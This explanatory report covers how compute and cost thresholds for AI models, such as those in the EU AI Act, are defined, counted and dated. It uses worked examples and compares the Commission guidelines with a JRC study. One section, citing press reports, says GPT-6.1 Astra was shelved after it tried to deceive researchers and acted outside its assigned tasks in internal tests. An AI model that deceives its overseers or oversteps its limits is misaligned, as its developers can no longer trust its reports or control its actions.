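# When an AI system counts as having crossed a compute, cost or capability threshold: definitions in forecasting and law

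## The dates in a model's life and two ways to define a threshold

Governments and forecasters often classify AI models by numerical thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a computing cost of $100 million. Forecasting questions can use the same kind of threshold, such as whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 operations before a given year.

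Whoever writes a threshold has to choose both a number and the event that counts as crossing it. Operations accumulate over weeks or months of training, the company then continues working on the model, and the public may learn the total much later or never.

### From the first operation to release

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little as it works through training data. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of the arithmetic this takes, and training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare this total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing it with a computer's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. Their example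 is Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A single A100 would need about ten thousand years at the same speed to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Most of the operations have traditionally gone into pre-training, the large first run in which a model acquires general abilities from a broad mass of data. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly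 from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use, rather than from size alone.

During training, developers save copies of the model, known as checkpoints or snapshots. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is an unfinished model, but the developer can test or use it while training continues.

Staff often start using a model before anyone outside the company can. This is called internal deployment, and it may last for weeks. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models whose developers appear to have used them internally before release, and notes that a company may also keep a model to itself for its whole lifetime. Researchers disagree about whether the term should cover only models used exclusively by their developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects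 that restriction, because a company can use a publicly available model for its most sensitive research work. For dating a new model, however, the exclusive period is the one that matters, because the model is already in use but has no release date.

A model's release consists of several events. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, announced its model Kimi K3 and opened hosted access on July 16, 2026, but published the weights (the model's parameters, for others to download) eleven days later. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run the model, so many people who can download it cannot run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which reports the case, proposes recording four separate milestones for every model: announcement, hosted availability, availability of the weights, and deployment by particular users.

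The stages in a model's life can be far apart, as they were for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic writes that early signs during training suggested very strong general capabilities. The company held a 24-hour internal review and then, on February 24, 2026, made a first early version available to its staff. Because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. When the company published the system card in April, the model had a date of first internal use but no date of general release.

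### One invented run

Real developers seldom publish all these dates, so an invented run is more useful for comparing definitions. A developer has 100,000 accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, and in this run they achieve 40% of their peak on average. Together they perform

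100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

The run performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a day of 86,400 seconds. It therefore passes 10^25 FLOP on day 3 and 10^26 FLOP on day 29. Pre-training ends on day 60 at about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The company decides on the run on day -14, two weeks before the run begins. After pre-training, the company starts post-training, whose operations these figures leave out. Staff begin to use the model on day 75, and the company releases it on day 150. On day 180, an outside research group publishes the first credible estimate that the model's training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

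None of these gaps is unusually long. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 (*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026), while the invented company takes only three months from the end of pre-training to release. Sixty days is not long for a training run either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and estimates that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense. A nine-month run at constant speed that ended at ten times a threshold would cross it in the fourth week, about eight months before the end.

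The day of crossing also depends on details that outsiders rarely know. With the same chips at 30% utilisation instead of 40%, the invented run would pass 10^26 on day 39, ten days later.

### Crossing the line and finishing the model

Under a first-crossing definition, a threshold is met when a run or checkpoint first passes it, whether or not a finished model follows. Some laws set the date earlier still, when a developer plans the crossing or can foresee it. Under a final-model definition, only a completed model can meet the threshold, and the date is usually when that model is completed, released or published. A rule-writer can also wait for a credible estimate that the finished model exceeds the threshold. For the invented run, these choices give the following dates, counted in days from the start of training.

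| Definition and event | Date for 10^25 FLOP | Date for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| First crossing, at the decision to run | -14 | -14 |
| First crossing, in the run itself | 3 | 29 |
| Final model, at the end of pre-training | 60 | 60 |
| Final model, at first internal use | 75 | 75 |
| Final model, at public release | 150 | 150 |
| Final model, at a credible outside estimate | 180 | 180 |

The top and bottom rows are 194 days apart, even though the chips, the model and the number in the rule are the same. A forecasting question that closed on day 100 would resolve "yes" if it were about whether a run had passed 10^26 and "no" if it were about whether anyone had released such a model. The level of the threshold affects only the date in the second row, the actual crossing, which comes 26 days later if the threshold is raised tenfold.

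When a run fails, the choice of definition determines whether the threshold was crossed at all. Suppose the developer gives up on day 40, at about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, because the results are poor. The run met a first-crossing definition on day 29, but it will never meet a final-model definition. Under a rule that dates the crossing from the decision to train, the threshold has been crossed even if the company cancels the project the day before training starts.

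The word "completed" is also imprecise. The end of pre-training can be identified from the developer's records, but post-training can continue during internal use and after release, so a final-model definition based on completion has to specify which version counts as complete. Day 60 in the table is one reading, and a lawyer could defend a later date.

### Two meanings of "first"

A "first crossing" is the moment within a single run when its total operations pass 10^26. "The first model past 10^26" is the earliest model from any developer to meet the threshold. Laws usually depend on the first crossing in each developer's own run, whereas forecasting questions often concern the first model from any developer.

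Which developer is first to cross a threshold can depend on the definition. Suppose a rival of the invented developer passes 10^26 FLOP on day 35 and releases its model on day 110. The invented developer's run passed 10^26 six days before the rival's, but the rival releases its model forty days earlier. A question about "the first AI to exceed 10^26 FLOP" therefore has two defensible answers unless its author specifies whether the date of passing 10^26 or the release date counts.

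The published record gives a release date for the first known model above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset with an estimate above that level. The run behind Grok-3 must have passed 10^26 some time before the release. Another company could have passed it even earlier without disclosing it, and that run could be missing from the dataset, which covers only publicly known models and adds them with a lag. The dataset therefore provides little evidence of when a run first passed 10^26.

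Estimates of this kind also vary in quality. Epoch AI grades its own figures, and it marks those for OpenAI's GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25) and GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25) as low-precision. It estimated the figure for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from benchmark scores. Its listing of GPT-4.1 as above 10^25 is speculative, based on the model's performance and the hardware OpenAI had by then. When an estimate rests on performance, deciding whether a model has crossed a compute threshold depends on judging its capability.

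### Why count operations at all

Regulators care about what a model can do and what harm could follow, and they use training compute as a stand-in for both. In past experiments, more training compute went with fewer errors in a model's predictions, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. Fewer errors tend to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these three links is loose, which leaves compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

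Their case for it is largely practical. A developer can calculate training compute cheaply, and can estimate it before training from the model's design and the amount of data. Cutting compute to stay below a threshold normally makes a model less capable, which discourages evasion. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can check the total without seeing the model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms and universities. Pistillo and colleagues make much the same argument and point to a passage in the EU AI Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles. It says companies can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold, because they allocate computing resources in advance. Capabilities, by contrast, can't be tested until there is a model.

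Training compute is a loose guide to capability, and looser than it was in 2024. GPT-5 was state of the art when OpenAI released it, but Epoch AI reports that it was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. Better algorithms also weaken the link between a fixed compute threshold and capability. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that improvements to language-model algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, so 10^26 FLOP produces a more capable model each year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and compute used at inference now matter more.

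Researchers disagree about whether and how governments should use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds three positions in the literature: some authors favour the thresholds if governments design them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies, and others would accept them only in combination with measures closer to the risk. Heim and Koessler, who belong to the first group, would use compute only as an initial filter and rely on capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more critical in tone but reaches a similar conclusion, that training compute works best as a cheap first screen if governments use it at all. Legislators still rely on training compute, and every threshold regime surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) bases its duties on it rather than on the compute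 a model uses when it runs.

Unlike most of these advantages, the head start depends on which date is chosen. On day -14 of the invented run, the developer can already estimate the run's total compute to within a useful margin but cannot yet test the model's capabilities. By day 150, it has had a working model for months and could have tested it thoroughly. A compute threshold that takes effect only at release therefore loses the head start, which is the one advantage that a better measure of risk could not also offer.

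### What depends on the date

*The California Report* calls this problem "determination time", meaning the time at which a quantity first becomes measurable. A company that learns early that a rule will cover it can prepare, but a government can hardly require care over training data from a company that discovers only after deployment that the rule applied to it. The date a rule-writer picks matters for the same reason. Security against model theft is most useful from the first days of the run, while checkpoints are accumulating, so a security duty that begins on day 150 comes too late.

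*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats starting a large training run and releasing a model as separate steps, either of which a company could still decide not to take. In the invented case, the company makes those decisions on day -14 and shortly before day 150. A threshold dated to the actual crossing on day 29 therefore comes too late to affect the decision to train, but early enough to affect the decision to release.

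It also comes before the model has done any work inside the company, and the period of internal use may grow longer. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the point expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. Twenty opinions are weak evidence about the future, but a rule that applies only on release will not cover a model that is never released.

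Early dates are harder to verify. On day 29, only the developer, and perhaps the company that rents it the chips, can tell that the run has passed 10^26. A regulator with the power to demand records can use that date, but a forecasting platform that relies on public sources has no firm evidence until day 180 in the invented case. Its question therefore also needs a rule for crossings that happen before the deadline but are proven only afterwards.

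## Counting compute: which operations belong to which model

The hypothetical run in the previous section passes 10^26 FLOP on day 29 only if we count pre-training alone. Developers also use compute beforehand for small experiments, generating training data and sometimes a failed run, and afterwards for post-training. Whether the run crosses the threshold, and when, depends on which of these operations count toward the model's total.

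### Three counts for one model

The narrowest count includes only the final training run. A wider count includes all compute that contributed to the finished model, which adds post-training and the generation of training data. The widest count covers all development compute, including experiments and discarded runs.

A second hypothetical example shows how much these totals can differ. The table lists one developer's work chronologically, with compute in units of 10^25 FLOP.

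| Activity | Final training run | Everything that contributed | All development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | – | – | 1.0 |
| Abandoned run | – | – | 3.0 |
| Generating private training data | – | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Post-training | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Evaluations | – | – | 0.5 |
| Total | 7.0 | 10.5 | 15.0 |

The project passes 10^26 FLOP halfway through pre-training if all development compute counts, halfway through post-training if only contributing operations count, and never if only the final run counts.

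Outsiders find the narrow count easiest to estimate, because developers who disclose anything tend to disclose the size of the model and of its training data. But developers have been moving work out of pre-training. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) estimate that post-training used about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before answering. They say they probably would not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

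A count that covers only the operations that adjust parameters can also leave out nearly all of the computation used in training. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to produce each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so more than 99% of the computation went into making the training data.

The trouble with the widest count is attribution. A company's experiments usually inform several later models, and no accounting rule can say how much of an experiment belongs to each. Erben and colleagues treat experimental branches as contributions to the general advance of the field, much like published research that a developer reads. (Spending on experiments raises the same problem for cost thresholds.)

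The European Union uses the middle count for its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111 of the AI Act refers to computation used across activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turns this into a rule for counting compute. The guidelines also use a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. For that threshold, the Commission counts only operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters, so a developer may need two different totals for one model.

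### Two formulas for estimating the total

Developers can estimate training compute from their hardware or from the design of the model. The hardware formula, which also lies behind the daily total of the first invented run, is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average utilisation. The European Commission applies it to an unnamed image generator whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Chip-hours already combine N and L, and 200,000 hours are 7.2 × 10^8 seconds. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is

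7.2 × 10^8 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

The architecture formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (the forward pass) and in about four more when the computer works out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass). One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data:

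6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The factor of 6 ignores some computation that grows with the length of the texts. The resulting error is small for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, P must be the number of active parameters. If such a model has a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, using the full number would overstate training compute twentyfold.

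The usual problem with the hardware formula is a missing input. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That gives N and narrows down H but leaves the length of the run unknown, and a 90-day run on those chips would use three times as many operations as a 30-day run.

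H can vary even for a given chip, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the peak speed. Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the first invented developer switched to a number format twice as fast and kept its utilisation at 40%, it would pass 10^26 on day 15 instead of day 29. Erben and colleagues suggest a much lower factor, about 0.16 instead of 6, for experimental networks that replace most multiplications with one-bit arithmetic. But they derive this factor from energy savings, so it fits badly with counting every operation equally.

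Across 23 models for which both estimates were possible, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. In the first invented run, that factor is the difference between crossing the threshold on day 29 and crossing it on day 41.

Which method works better depends partly on the rule. Hardware records cover everything that ran on a company's own chips, but they can't easily show which operations went into which technique, so a definition with many exclusions is hard to apply from them. Erben and colleagues advise regulators to avoid excluding particular techniques for this reason. Hardware records also leave out work on other companies' chips, such as when a developer buys training data generated by another company's closed model. The architecture formula can assign operations to each stage of training if someone knows the details of every stage.

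### What the Commission includes and leaves out

Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers (the EU's term for companies that develop models and put them on the market) should generally count all compute that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

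The rule on synthetic data adds the most to the total. Synthetic data are training data produced by another model or an earlier version of the same model. If they are not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that generated them, including those for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

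Discarded samples can account for most of the total compute. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps a tenth of them to train a model with 100 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the data takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the remaining trillion tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, takes 6 × 10^23. Generating the data therefore takes nearly seven times as many operations as training, and nine tenths of those operations produce text that the new model never sees.

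Several kinds of compute stay out of the total. The Commission leaves out:

- synthetic data that anyone can obtain, since a provider may be unable to tell them apart from other public data;
- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses;
- experiments that improve a model only through what humans learn from them, including failed attempts at generating data;
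- the training of a parent model in distillation, where one model learns to reproduce the outputs of another;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- repeated calculations that a developer performs only to save memory.

There is little difference between a discarded sample and a failed experiment. A developer that keeps one sample in a thousand has to count the operations for the whole batch, but one that finds the batch useless and deletes it counts none. This follows from counting only operations that contribute to the model, but it means that a month's total can depend on a decision the company makes later.

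The wording is also hard to apply to AI systems that do research. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model in whose training earlier models "played a substantial role". If the earlier models wrote private training data, their forward passes count. If they ran experiments and then improved the training method themselves, the exclusion for lessons "learnt by humans" does not obviously apply, and those experiments might count under the general rule. The Commission probably did not have this case in mind in July 2025.

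Providers may use any estimation method as long as, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The margin applies to the estimate and does not change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, and a model with any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold. With the same margin, the first invented run could cross the higher line of 10^26 at any time from day 23 to day 42, instead of on day 29.

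### The JRC study's three rules

Erben and colleagues wrote as outside experts, and their recommendations do not represent the Commission's position. They propose three rules to be used together as a single method.

An operation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games against itself meet the second condition, because each game reflected what the program could do at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

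Erben and colleagues want developers to report both a hardware estimate and an architecture estimate, and to compare the average of the two with the threshold. The type of average can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If the architecture estimate is 8.5 × 10^25 and the hardware estimate is 1.4 times as high, at 11.9 × 10^25, the geometric mean is about 1.006 × 10^26, just above the threshold, while the harmonic mean is about 9.9 × 10^25, just below it. Erben and colleagues use the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex.

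The remaining rule lets developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. Erben and colleagues defend this by arguing that thresholds distinguish between orders of magnitude. That is fair if the aim is to identify the largest models, but the rule works less well for determining when a model crossed a threshold. For example, a developer with 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP of tracked training and 2 × 10^25 FLOP of minor operations has passed 10^26 FLOP, but the minor operations are only 19% of its total, so it may not have tracked them in detail.

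Distillation shows how the rules interact. In one common form, a large "teacher" model gives the "student" model a probability for every possible next token, and the student learns to match them. The inclusion rule counts the teacher's forward passes but not its training. The allowance may then excuse the developer from tracking those passes. In a related technique, which the non-profit AllenAI used for its Tülu 405B model, a frozen reference copy of the model processes the training examples. The copy's operations count in principle but add very little to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage, including the training itself, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model.

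Their proposal and the Commission's guidelines often agree, but some differences are large.

| Operations | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private data that other models could also use | Count, with discarded samples | Leave out |
| Training a distillation teacher | Leave out | Leave out |
| A teacher's private outputs for one particular student | Count, if the rule on synthetic data applies | Count |
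| Training an auxiliary model | Leave out | Count only if the two models train each other |
| Joining existing models in a mixture of experts | Add them up | Take the largest |
| Failed runs | Leave out | Leave out |

The law supports the Commission in counting synthetic data generation, since recital 111 names it explicitly, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. They argue for leaving it out because a company that generates its own data should not have a higher compute total than one that buys the same data. In the example with 10 trillion tokens, the Commission's method would give a total of 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP and theirs 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

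Leaving out the teacher's training is harder to justify given the purpose of a compute threshold, because a student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the operations. Suppose a teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a student took 2 × 10^25 plus 5 × 10^24 to generate the teacher's outputs. The student's total is 2.5 × 10^25, even if it performs nearly as well as the teacher. But if the teacher's training were included, the same operations would count again for every student, and a company that learns from a competitor's closed model could not know the figure. Erben and colleagues add that no one can reliably convert an improvement that comes from another model into a number of operations. These are good reasons to exclude the teacher's training, but the exclusion makes compute a poor guide to what a distilled model can do.

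### When one model ends and the next begins

A cumulative total also depends on when counting starts and stops for a given model. Suppose a third developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 on a first round of post-training, then releases the model. Months later, it spends another 1.5 × 10^25 on a second round and replaces the public version. The total is 9.5 × 10^25 at release and 1.1 × 10^26 after the second round. It passes 10^26 a third of the way through that round, months after the public began using the model.

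No single run comes near the threshold, so a rule that looks at each run separately never applies, which also gives developers a reason to split their training. A rule that treats the second version as a new model and starts its count at zero gives it only 1.5 × 10^25 operations. But if the new model's count includes the operations used to produce its starting weights, its total is 1.1 × 10^26, the same as if the two versions were one model. Those last two approaches differ in whether the earlier version also counts as having crossed the threshold.

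The European Commission treats them as one model. In its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and everything that the same company later does to the model belongs to the same lifecycle, before or after release. The company must keep watching the total throughout. (The EU's own line is ten times lower, so this model would have passed it early in pre-training, and the duty to notify the Commission can begin even sooner.)

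The Commission's reading seems better, although a provider could object that recital 111 refers to enhancing a model "prior to deployment" and the second round comes after deployment. The second round still comes before the deployment of the version it produces. Under the provider's reading, a company could release a weak early version and then train it without limit. But neither recitals nor guidelines can override the articles of a law, so the question remains open until a court decides it.

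Treating all versions as one model can make release dates misleading. If the third developer first released its model in March and passed 10^26 operations in July, the model has a March release date and a total above 10^26. Someone asking in August whether any model released before June exceeds the threshold could answer yes, although no such model existed in June. A definition that relies on release dates should therefore use the release date of the version whose total exceeds the threshold.

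The developer could instead train two versions in parallel, making two copies of the base model and using 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on each, one for programming and one for conversation. Each set of weights would then have taken 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. On a literal reading of the Commission's lifecycle, however, both copies belong to one model, which has used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The guidelines leave unclear whether operations on separate branches should be added together. Counting by weights avoids this ambiguity because it includes only the operations that produced the particular parameters in use.

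The Commission's treatment of distillation raises the same question. If a company distils its own large model into a small one, the small model might be a later stage in the large model's lifecycle, and so have already crossed the threshold, or it might be a separate model whose compute total excludes the large model's training.

### Modification by another company

The European Commission applies a different test when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of a significant change.

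The test uses a fraction rather than a fixed number because the operations needed to train on a given amount of data grow with the number of parameters. Under a fixed number, someone could retrain a small model on a great deal of data without meeting the test, while light changes to a large model would meet it. The fraction corresponds roughly to a third as much training data as the original model used, whatever the model's size. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present.

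Suppose the third developer publishes its weights after the first round, at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company carries out the second round. That company does not become a provider, because its modification uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the original total (about 3.2 × 10^25). The second round takes the original developer past 10^26 FLOP only if that developer carries it out itself.

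If the outsider does not know the original model's compute total and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A modification of 1.5 × 10^25 is more than four times the first figure. Two companies could therefore make the same change to the same model, and only the one that lacked the original total would become a provider.

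A model can also cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold without any company being responsible for the crossing. If the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an outsider adds 2.5 × 10^24 by modifying it, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The original developer used less than 10^25, and the outsider is not a provider under the indicative test because the modification took slightly less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still find the modification significant, since the one-third fraction is only an indication, or designate the model on other grounds.

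### Merged models, continuous training and abandoned runs

Developers can combine models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. Both the European Commission and Erben and colleagues would count the earlier training toward the merged model's total, and Erben and colleagues specify that a shared base counts once. If two models start from the same base of 6 × 10^25 FLOP and each receives a further 2.5 × 10^25 of specialised training, each is below a 10^26 threshold, but the merged model totals 1.1 × 10^26 and crosses it without another training run. Counting shared training once also avoids inflating the total when a developer averages checkpoints from a single run, because each later checkpoint already includes the training behind the earlier ones.

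Compute is also a limited proxy for capability when models are merged, because merged models gain much less capability than the added operations would suggest. For averaged models, Erben and colleagues accept this mismatch and still add up the compute of the distinct parts. For a mixture of experts built from existing models, they recommend counting only the largest model's compute. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP, compared with 10^26 under the Commission's rule. They concede that a company could use their approach to hide operations, and they would reconsider it if companies began to do so.

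With continuous training, a model may have no last run. If the third developer had kept training its base of 8 × 10^25 FLOP at a rate of 2 × 10^24 a month, the total would have reached 10^26 after ten months, with no other event to mark the date. Under the Commission's lifecycle, any model that a company trains for long enough will pass any fixed threshold, even if each month's changes are minor. The company can still date the crossing from its own records. But a final-model definition has no completion date to use, so it needs something like a regular reporting day.

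A later model's total excludes an abandoned run only if the developer discards the weights. In the variant where the first invented developer gives up on day 40, a new run started from nothing needs the full 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A run restarted from the day-20 checkpoint begins with 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP and passes 10^26 after nine more days. In both cases, the new run's total excludes the operations from the last 20 days before the failure, but they still count towards the failed run itself under a first-crossing definition.

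### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled after the model tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relies on the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI confirmed the decision without giving a new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which cites Reuters.

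Because GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, it has crossed no threshold under a definition that counts models from their public release, however many operations it took. Under a definition that counts them from completion or first internal use, it may well have crossed one, since it was finished enough for OpenAI to test it against its launch standards.

Attributing GPT-6.1 Astra's operations is harder because it depends on how OpenAI made the model. If it had a large pre-training run of its own, it is a separate model with a separate total. If it is GPT-6 Astra with more post-training, both versions are one model under the Commission's lifecycle, and that model is already on the market. The extra training would then seem to count towards that model's total, although it contributed nothing to the version people can use. Gangwar notes that OpenAI also released models called GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna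 in September, and models that share a number don't necessarily share a base, so the name doesn't settle the question.

The successor's count also depends on what OpenAI does with the weights. If it trains the shelved version further and releases the result under another name, every operation counted for GPT-6.1 Astra also counts toward the successor. If it returns to the pre-trained base and repeats only the post-training, the base's operations count but those of the rejected post-training do not, as with any abandoned run. If it discards everything, the count starts from zero. The successor could therefore pass a threshold early in its training, late or never, and outsiders could not tell which unless OpenAI said where the training began.

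## Counting cost: which spending, at which prices

Applying a cost threshold requires deciding which operations count, as with a compute threshold, and then pricing them. Each chip in the first invented run performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. That costs $139 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and $97 million at $1.40. California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both used a $100 million threshold, so a run that ended just past 10^26 FLOP would be covered at the higher price but not the lower.

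Both prices are plausible. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for recent Chinese training runs, with a one-in-ten chance that it was below $1.50. A company that owns its chips pays no hourly price.

### Renting, owning and buying

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, use two methods to cost the final training runs of models released up to 2023. The simpler one multiplies chip-hours by a cloud company's rental price. The other treats the chips as the developer's property and charges the run for the value they lose while it lasts. Chips lose value because better ones keep appearing. At the historical rate of improvement, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, a chip is worth about 72% of its purchase price after one year. The cost of the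 run is then approximately

value of one chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Electricity adds a little more.

If each chip in the invented run costs $30,000, including its share of the servers and network, a new one loses about $1.10 of value an hour. The run's 69 million chip-hours then cost $77 million before electricity. With year-old chips, the same run costs $56 million. Buying all 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion.

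The gaps are similar for real models. Cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average as those from the ownership method, and buying the hardware cost ten to a hundred times as much as the run. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the run cost $40 million by the ownership method and the hardware cost $800 million. They recommend the ownership method for the largest models, whose developers usually own their chips or have private rental deals.

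One drawback of using the ownership method for a legal threshold is that some chips have no purchase price. Google designs its own TPU chips and doesn't sell them. Estimates for one version ranged from $2,203, based on manufacturing costs, to $12,119, based on the price of comparable chips. Even for chips with a known price, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times their central estimate. If an outside estimate is $100 million, the true cost could therefore be anywhere from $30 million to $400 million, whereas the European Commission asks developers to estimate compute to within 30%.

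A few developers have published figures that can be used to check cost estimates. Meta's training log for its model OPT-175B lists a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The estimate was $1.5 million with the rental method and $700,000 with the ownership method.

More recent runs cost far more. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million, or about $2 an hour. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in July 2026, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about $98 million per 10^26 FLOP, so a run that barely passed 10^26 at the same efficiency and price would fall just short of a $100 million threshold. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's database, estimates that the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4.

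### The final run and the work around it

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They multiplied the compute of the final run by 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, to allow for experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning and evaluations. They then added research staff pay, which, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total.

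These choices give the following costs for a run that ends just past 10^26 FLOP. The figures exclude electricity, and the row that includes staff assumes pay is 40% of the total.

| What counts | Cost in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
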